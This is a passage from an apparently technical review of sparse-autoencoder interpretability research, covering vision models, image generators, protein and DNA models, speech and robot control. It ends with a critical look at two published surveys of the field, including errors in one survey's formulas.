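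Shared latents also let researchers name a CLIP latent by finding the word or phrase whose vector lies closest to the latent's direction. Kaushik and colleagues used this to interpret a probe for blonde hair in photographs of celebrities. The names of the latents that contributed most included "cactus" and "polar bear" with the standard dictionary, but "blond girl" and "blonde woman" with the group-sparse one, which shows that the probe relied on gender. In a model that joins music and text, codes from the standard dictionary identified the genre of a piece 38% of the time, compared with 71% for both group-sparse codes and the original vectors.

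### Chat models that accept pictures

LLaVA, an open chat model, passes a picture through CLIP and converts the patch vectors into inputs for a language model. Pach and colleagues inserted a sparse autoencoder after the CLIP stage and fixed one latent at a chosen value on every patch. In one test, they gave the model a blank white image and asked for a love poem. As they raised a latent for pencils, the poem took on pencil-like qualities and finally became a poem about pencils. When they set a latent for knives to a negative value, the model left the knives out of its description of a chopping board but still mentioned the strawberries.

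They also measured the effect across 1,000 latents by asking the model for a one-word description of the white image. With steering, the CLIP similarity between the answer and the latent's top images rose from 0.21 to 0.26. The average is 0.19 for random pairs of pictures and class names and 0.28 for correct pairs, so the increase was about half the difference between the two.

Olson and colleagues looked for latents inside LLaVA's language model that respond to a concept in both text and images. They asked the model "What is a clock?" without a picture, then showed it a picture of a clock and asked for a description. Many of the same latents were among the most active in both cases, a result they call preliminary. However, they took the activations for the picture from the model's written answer, which was probably about clocks, so the overlap may have little to do with vision.

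In *SAE++*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to group visual latents. Like Leask and colleagues, they trained a second autoencoder on the decoder columns of the first, but they trained the two together so that the grouping also influenced which directions the first one learned. "Truck" and "jeep" latents, for example, both fall under a second-level "vehicle" latent. They scored each group by the average similarity between the images that activate its members. SAE++ had the highest mean score in all 12 combinations of three chat models and four image collections. On ImageNet pictures in Qwen3-VL, it scored 0.78, compared with 0.58 for a Matryoshka dictionary.

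A high score on this test can mean that a group's latents are duplicates, whereas a useful group would contain different things of the same kind. The median group in the same comparison scored 1.00, so its latents respond to practically the same images. When Zhao and colleagues stopped the second level from influencing the first, the mean score fell to between 0.63 and 0.71, so joint training may work partly by making directions more similar.

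The steering test used ten groups, with 100 photographs for each. Four language models judged whether the concept appeared in Qwen3-VL's answer after insertion or disappeared after suppression.

| What they changed | Insertion succeeded | Suppression succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.6% | 0% |
| Random latents | 11.1% | 12.4% |
| Matching Matryoshka group | 40.9% | 23.6% |
| Best single SAE++ latent | 59.9% | 34.1% |
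| Whole SAE++ group | 71.0% | 40.1% |

Changing a group of latents moves the activation along several directions at once, so it may have worked better than changing a single latent partly because the total change was larger. Suppression failed more often than it worked. The judges considered only the target concept, so their judgments don't show how much the edits harmed the rest of the answer.

### Image generators

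A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing a little at a time, often over 50 steps. The same network runs at every step, but its input changes from almost pure noise to a nearly finished picture. Its activations therefore change too, and a dictionary trained at one step may fit another badly.

Some researchers trained a separate dictionary for each block of the network and each stage of image generation. Others chose SDXL-Turbo, which can make a picture in a single step. *SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) trained one dictionary on activations from every step, treating each position in the picture as a separate example. *SharedSAE* (Lei and Yao, 2026) extended this to four blocks of SDXL at once. It applies a small learned correction to each block's activations before they enter the shared encoder. It also gives each latent a bias that depends on the step,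 so the same input can activate the latent at one step but not at another.

With a single dictionary, Lei and Yao could follow a concept across blocks and denoising steps. Its activity began mainly in the earliest of the four blocks and moved to the middle and later ones as the noise disappeared. The dictionary explained 60% of the variance on average, compared with 51% for four separate dictionaries, but those four came from SDXL-Turbo's one-step process, so the two figures describe different activations. When the random starting noise changed, about seven of the ten latents chosen for a concept stayed the same with the single dictionary, compared with eight or nine with the separate ones.

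Editing is simpler in the text encoder, which processes the prompt before denoising begins. Olson and colleagues trained an autoencoder on Stable Diffusion's text encoder and kept the roughly 10% of latents that respond to nouns, adjectives and adverbs. They used a chat model to name each latent by comparing pictures made with and without it. Adding a latent's direction to the prompt's vectors produced pictures with elderly people, sunglasses or an anime style. They measured the effect by using CLIP to compare pictures with prompts for 100 combinations of prompt and attribute.

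| Picture | Prompt | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.264 |
| Edited | Original | 0.216 |
| Edited | Original plus the attribute | 0.228 |

Olson and colleagues emphasise that the edited pictures fit the prompt better once it mentions the attribute. But editing also lowered the match with the original prompt by 0.048, a side effect four times as large as the gain from adding the attribute to the prompt. Adding a word can change the similarity by itself, so comparing the original pictures with the longer prompt would be a useful control. The newer Stable Diffusion 3.5, which uses three text encoders, was much harder to steer.

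Removing a concept is more difficult, because the rest of the picture has to stay intact. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) studies the standard method, SAeUron. It scores each latent by taking the latent's share of all latent activity when the concept is present and subtracting its share when the concept is absent. A latent that accounts for 6% of the activity in pictures of horses and 1% elsewhere would score 0.05. To remove horses, SAeUron multiplies the highest-scoring latents by a negative number wherever they are active, then replaces the original activation with the decoded result.

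Cassano and colleagues found that weak multipliers left the horse in the picture, while strong ones covered it with artefacts. Latents are never negative during training, so decoding negative ones produces activations that the generator doesn't normally receive. Using the decoded result also introduces reconstruction error.

They therefore kept using the latents to detect the target but changed how they edited the activations. To remove a horse, their method finds each patch where a horse latent is more active than its average. It replaces that patch's activation with one from a random patch in the same picture where no horse latent is above its average. They tested this on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 20 kinds of object in 50 artistic styles, which uses classifiers to check that the target is gone and that other objects and styles remain. The average score was 95.3%, 3.8 points above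 the best earlier method based on sparse autoencoders. Although each replacement is an ordinary activation, the new arrangement of patches may still be unusual. If the object fills the whole picture, there is no patch to copy from, so the method uses random noise instead.

Lei and Yao subtract the selected directions from each block's output, which preserves the part that the dictionary misses, and they cap the change at every step. On 142 prompts that tend to produce nudity, an automatic detector flagged 59 of SDXL's original pictures and one after the edit. With the best competing method, it flagged 16. The detector also counts bare feet, bellies and armpits, which made up about two-thirds of the original detections, so most of what disappeared was fairly mild. The counts also don't show whether an unflagged picture contains a clothed person or is ruined.

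### Rediscovering the traits of fish and butterflies

Biologists have large collections of photographs and often don't know in advance which visible traits matter. Peng, Movva and colleagues recommend sparse autoencoders for this kind of problem. In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) tested the idea with DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. They tested it on traits that experts already know so that they could check the results against known answers.

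Researchers first trained a dictionary on about 56,000 photographs of fish, without labels for body parts. They then looked for the latent that best located each of ten body parts in another 4,600 photographs, where those parts had been outlined. Seven of the ten parts had a latent that passed the threshold for a match. Parts that cover few patches were the hardest to recover, which suggests the method could easily miss a rare trait.

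The butterfly test is closer to real research. *Heliconius erato* and *Heliconius melpomene* have evolved to look almost identical where they live together, and biologists tell them apart by small differences in the wings. Beattie and colleagues trained dictionaries on 24,800 butterfly photographs and took each latent's highest value on each photograph. They then ranked the latents by

selectivity = 2 × |AUC − ½|

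where AUC measures how well those values separate the two species. A latent with an AUC of 0.9 has a selectivity of 0.8, and a useless one has 0. The ranking needs species labels but no description of any trait.

An expert on the wing patterns, who is also a co-author, examined the five highest-ranked latents for each of three pairs of lookalikes. In every pair, three to five of them matched known diagnostic traits, including the top-ranked one. The three top-ranked latents, one per pair, concerned the fringe of the hindwing, the shape of the hindwing's rays and the position of a red patch on the forewing. The *melpomene* photograph that most activated one of these three turned out to show an *erato* that had been mislabelled in the collection.

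The sample is only 15 latents, and the expert had a stake in the result. Beattie and colleagues showed on ordinary scenes that a sparse autoencoder finds labelled objects better than principal components or clustering, but they report no such comparison for the butterflies. They also do not claim to have discovered anything new. The latents that matched no known trait, up to two for each pair, could reflect real differences that nobody has recorded or differences in how the specimens were photographed.

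## How has the method been adapted to proteins, genomes, speech and robots?

Beattie and colleagues needed an expert to judge whether their butterfly latents matched known traits. For proteins, much of this expert knowledge is already in public databases, so researchers can compare thousands of latents with it automatically. A protein is a chain of amino acids, written as a string of letters, one for each amino acid. Protein language models learn from millions of these strings by predicting hidden letters. Each amino acid is a token with its own activation, so the standard recipe needs no changes.

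*InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) applied the recipe to the smallest version of Meta's ESM-2, which has 8 million parameters and six layers. Simon and Zou collected the model's activations, each a vector of 320 numbers, on 5 million proteins and trained a dictionary of 10,240 latents for each layer.

### Matching latents to a database

Their labels came from Swiss-Prot, a collection of protein records that experts have reviewed. A record may mark the amino acids that bind zinc, for example, or the stretch that forms a domain, a section of the protein with its own structure and often its own job. Simon and Zou tested how well each latent predicts each of 433 such concepts. They counted a latent as active when its value was above a threshold, and calculated

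precision = active positions with the label / all active positions

recall = labelled domains with at least one active position / all labelled domains

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Recall here counts whole domains rather than individual amino acids. For example, one latent activates on just two amino acids in each tyrosine recombinase domain, part of an enzyme that cuts and rejoins DNA. It activates in all 45 of these domains in the test set and nowhere else, but because each domain is hundreds of amino acids long, ordinary recall would be 0.011 and F1 about 0.02. Counting domains raises both scores to 1. A high score therefore means that the latent reliably marks a domain, though it may not cover all of it.

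Simon and Zou chose the thresholds and the best matches on 25,000 proteins and checked them on another 25,000. In the best layer, latents matched 143 concepts with an F1 above 0.5, compared with 15 for the activation's own coordinates, which they call neurons. They also report up to 2,548 matching latents in a layer, compared with 46 neurons. But the dictionary has 32 times as many units, so the gap is smaller as a proportion, with matches amounting to 25% of the latents and 14% of the neurons. The figure of 2,548 probably counts some latents more than once, because they say that fewer than 20% of latents get a label from Swiss-Prot. The test also put neurons at a disadvantage by looking only for high values, since a coordinate can also signal something with a strongly negative value.

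Better evidence comes from a control experiment in which Simon and Zou shuffled ESM-2's weights and trained new dictionaries on the shuffled model. Hundreds of the new latents responded to a particular amino acid, but none matched a Swiss-Prot concept. In large language models, by contrast, latents from random and trained versions had similar interpretability scores. Matching Swiss-Prot concepts is a stricter test because most of them depend on more than which amino acid is present.

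Larger models contain more of these concepts. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used the same method with 476 concepts and 20,480 latents. On the 8-million-parameter ESM-2, a Matryoshka dictionary matched 72 concepts and a TopK dictionary matched 95. On the 3-billion-parameter version, each matched 233, so model size mattered far more than dictionary design. Simon and Zou found 143 concepts in the same 8-million-parameter model, which shows that counts from different studies are hard to compare.

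### When the database may be wrong

If a latent matches a concept closely, its apparent mistakes are worth checking because the database may be missing a label. Simon and Zou found a latent that is active on a single amino acid in the Nudix box, a short motif that binds metal ions. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had a Nudix label in Swiss-Prot. InterPro, a database that combines several classification methods, lists a Nudix motif for the remaining protein. InterPro also supported a second missing label, for a type of protein-cutting enzyme. A third latent suggested unrecorded binding sites in a group of bacterial enzymes, but these still need validation.

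The InterPro entries are independent support, but they confirm only that the motif or domain is somewhere in the protein. They also show that the latent matches something biologists already knew, which is a less significant result than finding a new motif.

Simon and Zou also checked whether latents affect the model's predictions. In collagen, the amino acid glycine occurs at every third position, and three latents are active on this pattern. They gave ESM-2 a short sequence with a glycine and, three places later, a hidden amino acid. Raising the three latents only at the glycine made the model more likely to predict another glycine at the hidden position. Latents for glycine in general affected only the position where they were raised. The pattern is simple, but the edit had the effect expected from the latents' activity on natural proteins.

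### Protein families and unexplained latents

Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, trained TopK dictionaries on a version of ESM-2 with 650 million parameters. Many of the dictionaries' latents respond mainly to a single family of related proteins. One responds strongly to the central helix of beta-lactamases, enzymes that break down penicillin and similar antibiotics, but hardly at all to similar helices in other proteins. They conclude that the model has learned to represent protein families internally.

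The model may represent protein families, but the dictionary may exaggerate this, because the number of family-specific latents depends partly on the training settings. Allowing fewer active latents or widening the dictionary produced more of them. As with the "blue square" latent, sparsity favours a single latent for "helix in a beta-lactamase".

Databases contain only concepts that someone has recorded, so Adams and colleagues also started from known properties of whole proteins. They averaged each latent's value over a protein, trained linear models to predict a property from these averages, and inspected the latents with the largest weights. The linear models predicted about as well as ones trained on the raw activations.

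For proteins that belong in the cell's nucleus, one of the top latents was active on a known signal, made of two clusters of the amino acids lysine and arginine separated by 10 to 12 other amino acids. Heat resistance depended largely on simple counts, such as how little glutamine a protein contains. One latent that helped to predict whether a protein sits in a membrane was active on runs of alanine. Adams and colleagues, who did no laboratory experiments to explain this, say it could reflect an undiscovered mechanism, a bias in the data or a fault in either network.

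### Why pairs of positions need another design

A model that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape has to determine which parts lie close together. Boltz-2, which predicts how proteins and other molecules fit together, therefore keeps two kinds of activation, a vector sᵢ for each token i and a vector pᵢⱼ for each ordered pair of tokens. A structure with 300 tokens has 90,000 pair vectors, so an ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on the pairs would produce 90,000 codes for that one structure. It would also miss any concept that the model represents jointly in its token and pair vectors.

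Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *PairSAE*, instead give each token a single code that has to reconstruct both. They first put all the pair vectors in which token i comes first into one long row. Singular value decomposition, a standard compression method, reduces the row to a few numbers. They do the same for the pairs in which i comes second, and join the two short lists into mᵢ. The autoencoder then computes

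zᵢ = BatchTopK(W_enc[sᵢ, mᵢ] + b_enc)

ŝᵢ = Dzᵢ + b_dec

p̂ᵢⱼ = D_row zᵢ + D_col zⱼ + b_pair

Here [sᵢ, mᵢ] is the token's vector followed by the summary of its pairs. The loss adds up the errors in both reconstructions, using the nested groups of Matryoshka training.

This design keeps the number of codes manageable, but the last formula limits what it can represent. It adds a contribution from one token to a contribution from the other, so it can't express which tokens belong together. Suppose that four cysteines, a kind of amino acid, form two chemical bonds called disulfide bonds, one joining 1 to 2 and the other joining 3 to 4. Suppose also that one entry of the pair vector should be 1 for a bonded pair and 0 otherwise. Whatever the codes are, the formula requires

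p̂₁₂ + p̂₃₄ = p̂₁₄ + p̂₃₂

The left side should be 2 and the right side 0, but the best compromise is 0.5 for all four pairs. A latent can still mark a cysteine as bonded, and one matched disulfide bonds with an F1 of 0.79, but the cysteine's partner can't be identified from the codes.

Migliorini and colleagues trained dictionaries on two layers of Boltz-2, using proteins bound to small molecules. In the better layer, latents reached an F1 of at least 0.5 for 29% of database concepts when recall counted individual positions, and for 53% when it counted whole complexes. The corresponding figures for ESM-2 neurons were 0.8% and 20%. Because this comparison changes both the model and the kind of unit, it does not show that latents are better than Boltz-2's own neurons or that including pair information helps. A dictionary trained only on Boltz-2's token vectors would test the second point.

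They also used the latents to predict Boltz-2's estimate of how tightly a small molecule binds to its protein. A linear model using 291 of the 16,384 latents accounted for 53% of the variance in that estimate on a separate set of complexes. This helps to explain Boltz-2 but is only weak evidence about real binding. Most of the influential latents were active on the small molecules, which have few labels, and the researchers couldn't say what those latents represented.

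### A virus detector inside a DNA model

Evo 2, a model from the nonprofit Arc Institute, processes DNA one letter at a time. According to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, its training data contained 9 trillion letters from every major branch of life. In *Interpreting Evo 2*, the company Goodfire describes training a BatchTopK dictionary on layer 26 of the 32 layers in the 7-billion-parameter version. Goodfire suggests that useful latents appear this late because Evo 2 predicts mainly among four letters. After the relevant pattern is detected, the model may need fewer layers to produce its prediction than a language model with a large vocabulary.

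Its best-studied latent, number 19746, marks prophages, which are viruses whose DNA has become part of a bacterium's genome. It is also active on CRISPR spacers, short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria keep from past infections. The latent still became active when researchers replaced the spacers with scrambled sequences, so it doesn't depend on having memorised particular viruses. Since the scrambled sequences were not viral, it must also be responding to the DNA around the spacers.

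In *LAMBDA*, Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026) independently tested this latent on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. It marked the prophages clearly in some genomes, but in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. They scored each method by a correlation, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. After they smoothed and filtered its activity, the latent averaged 0.636. A classifier trained on Evo 2's activations scored 0.680, and geNomad, a specialised tool, scored about 0.79. The latent's score is good for a single latent, but the result fits the pattern from text and images, where a classifier trained for the task usually does at least as well.

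In the same study, the researchers checked how many apparent false alarms were discoveries. They examined the genes in 305 regions outside the known prophages, each flagged by at least two of the DNA models in the benchmark, and judged 22 likely to be viral and 92 possibly viral. Most of the others had only weak signs of a virus or looked like other kinds of mobile DNA. A latent's unexplained activity is therefore worth investigating, but often won't lead to a discovery.

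### From mutations to brain scans

Medical researchers want to know which mutations stop a protein from working. In deep mutational scanning, a laboratory makes many variants of a protein and measures how well each one works. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* compares such measurements with latents that match labels like "ATP binding site". For each mutation, the researchers counted the positions where one of these latents fell below its value in the normal protein. The more positions where this happened, the more function the protein had lost. The researchers had not trained the dictionary on these measurements, so the comparison is a real test against experimental data. The result is still a correlation, because a harmful mutation may disturb many latents without any of them revealing the cause.

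*GOLF* uses weaker labels. It looks for ESM-2 latents associated with harmful variants of myocilin, a protein linked to glaucoma, but it takes its measure of harm from another model, EVE. Both models learned from natural protein sequences, so agreement between them may reflect patterns in those sequences rather than effects on patients.

Fine-tuning can also influence what a dictionary finds. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* studies nanobodies, small antibody fragments useful in drug development. The researchers first fine-tuned a protein model to predict the temperature at which these fragments lose their shape, then trained a dictionary on its activations for 100,000 sequences. They acknowledge that the dictionary depends on this fine-tuning. Its latents for heat stability might therefore not exist in the original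 model.

Adams and colleagues cite earlier attempts in cell biology to extract features from models of microscope images and of single cells, but note that those studies had not used probes to connect the features with functional labels.

Brain recordings can serve as labels too. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain*, compared latents from six image models with brain scans of eight people looking at the same photographs. For each small volume of the visual cortex, they found the latent whose values across the photographs were most similar to the brain's response. The highest similarity was 0.76, but the average for these best matches was only 0.24. They computed the latents without the ReLU, so each value was just a weighted sum of the original activation. The comparison therefore can't show that sparse codes resemble the brain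 more than other weighted sums do.

### Short frames of sound

A recording isn't already divided into letters or words, so a speech model divides it by time. OpenAI's Whisper, for example, turns 30 seconds of audio into 1,500 frames and computes an activation for each. An autoencoder can treat a frame as it would a token, but a frame lasts only 20 milliseconds, shorter than most things a listener could name. A 100-millisecond vowel spans five frames. To interpret a latent, people therefore need to hear the sound around the frames where it is active.

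Recordings annotated with the start and end of each speech sound can supply the labels, and the recall rule for proteins suits them well. If each "sh" lasted five frames, a latent active on one frame of every "sh" would have a recall of 0.2 when counting frames, but 1 when counting whole sounds.

An hour of speech gives 180,000 activations, but neighbouring frames are very similar, and all of them may come from one voice and one microphone. A latent that seems to detect a vowel may instead be detecting a speaker who uses that vowel often, so a fair test needs speakers who were not in the training recordings.

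### Robots that succeed or fail

A vision-language-action model controls a robot by turning camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (October 2026), Rogers, Lin and Brown studied OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They ran it 50 times on each of ten household tasks in a simulator. The robot succeeded in 51.6% of the 500 attempts and ran out of time after 520 steps in the rest.

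At each step, they averaged the first layer's activations over the camera image. They then trained a TopK autoencoder with 2,048 latents, 64 of them active at a time. This dictionary is small, with half as many latents as the activations have dimensions (4,096). The data are also limited, since 500 attempts give at most 260,000 averaged activations.

To predict failure, they trained simple classifiers on either latents or raw activations, averaged over the previous 40 steps. On attempts held back from training, the AUC was 0.81 with latents and 0.80 with raw activations, so the dictionary kept the useful information but barely improved prediction.

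A warning is useful only if the robot can still recover, so Rogers and colleagues returned the simulator to saved moments in each failed attempt and let the model try again, to find the point after which it almost never succeeded. Before that point, the AUC was 0.71 for latents and 0.65 for raw activations, with widely overlapping margins of error. An alarm set to go off at a predicted failure risk of 50% came in time for 88% of failures, but it also went off in 64% of successful attempts. When the threshold was 90%, the alarm came in time for 33% of failures and went off in 14% of successful attempts.

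Some individual latents were closely associated with whether the robot succeeded. Of the 30 attempts that most activated latent 480, 29 failed. This latent was typically active when the robot had stopped moving near the object it was supposed to pick up. In one task, the robot reached a coffee pot and stayed in contact with it but never carried it to the stove. Of the 30 attempts that most activated latent 1578, 28 succeeded. Its description was about carrying a grasped object towards a basket, and by that point the robot has already done most of the task.

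Differences between the tasks explain some of this. The robot succeeded in 12% of attempts to put two coffee pots on a stove, but in 80% of attempts to put away a book. A latent that responded only to the coffee-pot task would be expected to show about 26 failures in 30 attempts. Latent 480's top attempts came from four tasks, so it probably responds to more than that one task, but a fairer comparison would include a baseline that predicts failure from the task alone. The activations also come from the first layer, so the latents may mostly describe the camera image. That would be enough to predict failure even if the model has no internal sign of coming failure.

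Rogers and colleagues had a second model watch clips and describe what happened as each latent became more active. Using the descriptions to identify the right clips gave an average AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.58 when they shuffled the descriptions. Quality varied, and one description of a failure latent scored 0.42, worse than guessing.

### Labels, data and experiments

The table compares the four fields where researchers have measured latents against outside labels.

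| Field | One activation for each | Labels | Data | Strongest check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein sequences | Amino acid | Expert databases | 5 million proteins in Simon and Zou | Agreement with laboratory measurements of mutations |
| Protein structures | Token, plus every pair | The same databases, with few labels for small molecules | 980 complexes to fit the binding model | Prediction on separate complexes |
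| DNA | Letter | Marked genes and prophages | 1 billion letters for the dictionary | Independent test on 80 genomes |
| Robot control | Time step | Success or failure | 500 simulated attempts | Prediction on attempts held back from training |

Data is no longer much of a limit for proteins. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) describes a public dictionary for a newer model with 6 billion parameters. The dictionary has 16,384 latents, with 64 active on each amino acid, and anyone can download their values for 6.8 billion proteins. Labels are scarcer and cover only what biologists have already recorded.

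All the checks in the table are correlations. The collagen experiment goes further by changing a latent, but it tests the model's predictions, not a real protein. Laboratory tests have confirmed the behaviour of DNA that Evo 2 produced, but other predictive models guided that design. Goodfire said that steering Evo 2 with latents was at an early stage.

Robotics has the simplest labels, but it offers one of the easiest ways to test cause and effect. Rogers and colleagues did not try editing latents themselves, but they cite other teams that have changed a robot's behaviour this way. Rogers and colleagues could restart failing attempts from saved moments, hold latent 480 at zero, and count how many more succeed.

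## What do the published surveys cover, and how reliable are they?

The two surveys devoted to sparse autoencoders concentrate on language models and do not cover proteins, DNA or robots. Shu and colleagues posted the first in March 2025, and it appeared that November in the proceedings of EMNLP, a large conference on language processing. Lamsiyah and colleagues followed in October 2026. The first survey mainly catalogues methods, while the second reviews what studies using those methods have established and reaches more cautious conclusions.

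### A catalogue of methods

Shu and colleagues sort changes to the standard recipe into new architectures and new training strategies. Their six architectures include Gated, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Switch autoencoders. A Switch autoencoder divides the dictionary among several smaller autoencoders and sends each activation to only one of them. With 16 smaller autoencoders of equal size, the encoder computes about a sixteenth as many readings, but each activation can use only the latents in the autoencoder that receives it.

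One of the seven training strategies saves computation by training a single dictionary for several layers with similar activations. Another reverses the TopK rule by making each latent active on a fixed number of tokens. This prevents dead latents, but it forces a latent for commas to be active as often as one for Arabic script.

A third strategy is to train several autoencoders together and penalise them for learning different directions. This should make their dictionaries more alike, but agreement is weaker evidence of real features when the training rewards it.

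A fourth aims at rare concepts. It trains on texts from one subject and replaces the average loss over N activations with

(1/t) log[(e^(tL₁) + e^(tL₂) + … + e^(tL_N))/N]

where Lᵢ is the loss on activation i. For losses of 1 and 3, the ordinary average is 2, while this one is 2.43 at t = 1. The badly reconstructed activation therefore counts for more.

The survey divides explanations into input-based and output-based, and evaluation measures into structural and functional. Structural measures check whether the training objectives were met, which are accurate reconstruction and few active latents. Functional measures check whether the latents are interpretable and whether they generalize to new data or tasks. The survey includes SCR and TPP, the two measures that Chanin's 2026 audit recommended dropping.

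Shu and colleagues also ran a small experiment comparing five Gemma Scope dictionaries for the same layer that differed only in sparsity. Explained variance rose from 0.824 with about 22 active latents to 0.941 with about 472, while absorption was lowest in the dictionary with a nominal L0 of 176. The comparison is fair, but it covers only one layer of one model.

Their result for Llama Scope is much less trustworthy. They report 869 active latents per token, but He and colleagues trained those dictionaries to use 50. A likely explanation is that the dictionary was run incorrectly, for example on activations at the wrong scale. The survey attributes this dictionary's very low absorption score to the large number of active latents, so the score is probably weak evidence of how Llama Scope performs in normal use.

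### Errors in the 2025 survey

The most important error concerns feature absorption. In the main text of the June 2025 preprint, Shu and colleagues describe the absorption score as a test of whether one latent holds several independent concepts, which is polysemanticity. Chanin and colleagues use "absorption" for a latent that stays inactive where a narrower one activates in its place. An appendix to the survey describes absorption correctly, but someone who reads only the main text would look for the wrong fault.

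Suppose a latent is active on 80 of 100 words that start with S, and on nothing else. Every word that activates it fits its description, so a search for mixed concepts would not detect the fault, which is that the latent misses the other 20 words. The mistaken definition also suggests that a wider dictionary might help by separating the concepts, but Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in wider dictionaries.

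There is some truth in the survey's wording, because the narrower latent does carry two concepts, but they aren't independent.

A second error is in the formula for finding the texts that activate a latent most. The survey scores each text by

x·d_j

which measures how far the activation extends along the latent's decoder column. The latent's actual value is the encoder's output, ReLU(w_j·x + b_j). If the encoder row w_j and the decoder column d_j point the same way, both formulas rank the active texts in the same order. Training can make them diverge, however, and absorption is a case where it does. Take a general latent with encoder row g₁ − g₂, decoder column g₁ and no bias, where g₁ stands for "starts with S" and g₂ for "short".

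| Word | Activation | Survey's score | Latent's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "snake" | g₁ | 1 | 1 |
| "short" | 2g₁ + 2g₂ | 2 | 0 |

The survey's formula ranks "short" first, although the latent is inactive on it. Software written from this formula would therefore hide the failures that an absorption test should find. Neuronpedia's published examples are unaffected because they record the encoder's output, which the survey defines correctly a few pages earlier.

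Another formula in the survey is inverted. Researchers sometimes cut words from a text to find the part that activates a latent, and keep the shortened text if it retains at least half of the original activation. The survey's description of this test is correct, but its formula divides the original activation by the shortened text's activation. If cutting reduced the activation from 10 to 1, the formula would give 10 instead of 0.1, and the shortened text would pass when it should fail.

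The survey also wrongly says that RAVEL uses a language model to write and assess descriptions of latents. RAVEL tests edits to latents, and it is one of SAEBench's few tests of cause and effect.

The survey also makes less serious errors. It credits both founding studies of 2023 to Anthropic, although only *Towards Monosemanticity* is Anthropic's. It calls the latent for sycophantic praise in Claude 3 Sonnet a neuron. Its claim that training dictionaries takes more compute than training the model itself is wrong for Gemma Scope. The conference version may have corrected some of these errors, but the preprint's definitions and formulas need checking against the original papers before anyone relies on them.

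### Four claims that need different evidence

Lamsiyah and colleagues argue that studies of sparse autoencoders can succeed in four different ways, and that success in one doesn't imply success in another. Recoverability means finding a specified structure, which researchers can test directly only on artificial data. Semantic interpretability means that a description accurately predicts when a latent is active or what it does. Mechanistic faithfulness means that an explanation identifies a computation the original model uses. Behavioural utility means success at a practical task.

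For example, a latent may be accurately described as representing negative reviews, and increasing its activation may make the model write complaints, even if the model uses something else to judge reviews. The latent would then be interpretable and useful, but an explanation that says the model uses it to judge reviews would be wrong.

The survey sets out what would count as weak, moderate and stronger evidence. The table gives its criteria in shortened form.

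| Claim | Weak | Moderate | Stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description fits a latent | Selected examples that activate it | Correct predictions on new texts, with and without the property | The description also survives counterexamples and distinguishes the latent from similar ones |
| Latents predict an outcome | A correlation in the training data | Accuracy on new data, compared with a relevant baseline | Equal access to labels, tests in new settings, and checks for confounding and leaked data |
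| A latent plays a part in a computation | It is active at the same time as others, or behaviour changes without proper controls | A targeted edit has the predicted effect | Controls for reconstruction error, and tests of other routes through the model |
| Latents can control behaviour | A few selected successes | Better results than a baseline, with side effects measured | Comparable methods of selection, and tests of robustness and of how long the effect lasts |

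By these criteria, the robot study by Rogers and colleagues offers moderate evidence for prediction, because it tested new attempts and included raw activations as a baseline. A higher rating would require ruling out differences between tasks as an explanation.

Each grade applies to one claim in one setting, so a paper can have strong evidence that its latents predict something but weak evidence that the model uses them. This is the survey's most useful idea, but the table has no row for recoverability and divides utility into prediction and control. It also doesn't say how many similar latents a description must be tested against, or how large an effect must be, so two careful readers could assign different grades.

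Its standard for moderate evidence of a mechanism is also rather generous. The misleading patch that Makelov and colleagues described has the predicted effect on the output, but through a route that is normally inactive, so it could count as moderate evidence for a false explanation. Lamsiyah and colleagues work through the same example and say that a test of the natural route should weaken the claim, but a reader who uses only the table could miss that.

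### What the counts can show

Lamsiyah and colleagues searched Google Scholar, Semantic Scholar and the ACL Anthology, a library of language-processing papers, for work up to 12 October 2026, concentrating on 2024 to 2026 and on major conferences. They collected 199 records, merged five pairs of duplicates, and excluded 56 of the remaining 194 after checking their scope and sources, which left 138 studies. An online register lists the selection decisions, the labels and the figures taken from each source.

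They labelled each study by how it obtained or changed its dictionary, what it did with the latents, and which language task it addressed. A study can have several labels of each kind. The table shows how often each use of the latents occurred with each language task.

| Purpose | Describe | Predict | Trace a computation | Edit or build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic distinctions | 14 | 0 | 1 | 13 |
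| Knowledge and retrieval | 11 | 6 | 0 | 12 |
| Reasoning and adaptation | 15 | 3 | 8 | 15 |
| Control of behaviour | 14 | 6 | 2 | 16 |
| Text analysis | 5 | 7 | 0 | 5 |
| Speech and multimodal | 7 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| General methods | 58 | 1 | 2 | 14 |

At most 12 of the 138 studies have the "trace" label, which is the one closest to explaining how a model computes something. Another table in the survey sorts the same studies by dictionary design and contains 12 "trace" entries. Every study has at least one design label, so each "trace" study appears there at least once. This suggests that the studies in the sample seldom focused mainly on mechanisms, even though the field is called mechanistic interpretability.

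The figure doesn't show how common such work is in the field. The researchers recorded the contributions they used in their synthesis, so a missing secondary label may mean only that they didn't record it. Eight studies have linguistic structure as their main topic, but 15 have a linguistic label of some kind when secondary labels are counted. An "edit" label also doesn't show that the edit worked or that the study had good controls.

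The sample has one study from 2023, 18 from 2024, 53 from 2025 and 66 from 2026, but these counts don't measure the field's growth because each study is dated by the version cited. For example, the AbsTopK and AdaptiveK papers both came out in 2025 but appear in the bibliography as 2026 publications.

Assigning the labels also requires judgement. For example, a study that edits groups of latents that are active together doesn't automatically receive the "trace" label, because latents can be active together without one influencing another. The rule is sensible, but the survey doesn't report how often independent coders would agree on such cases.

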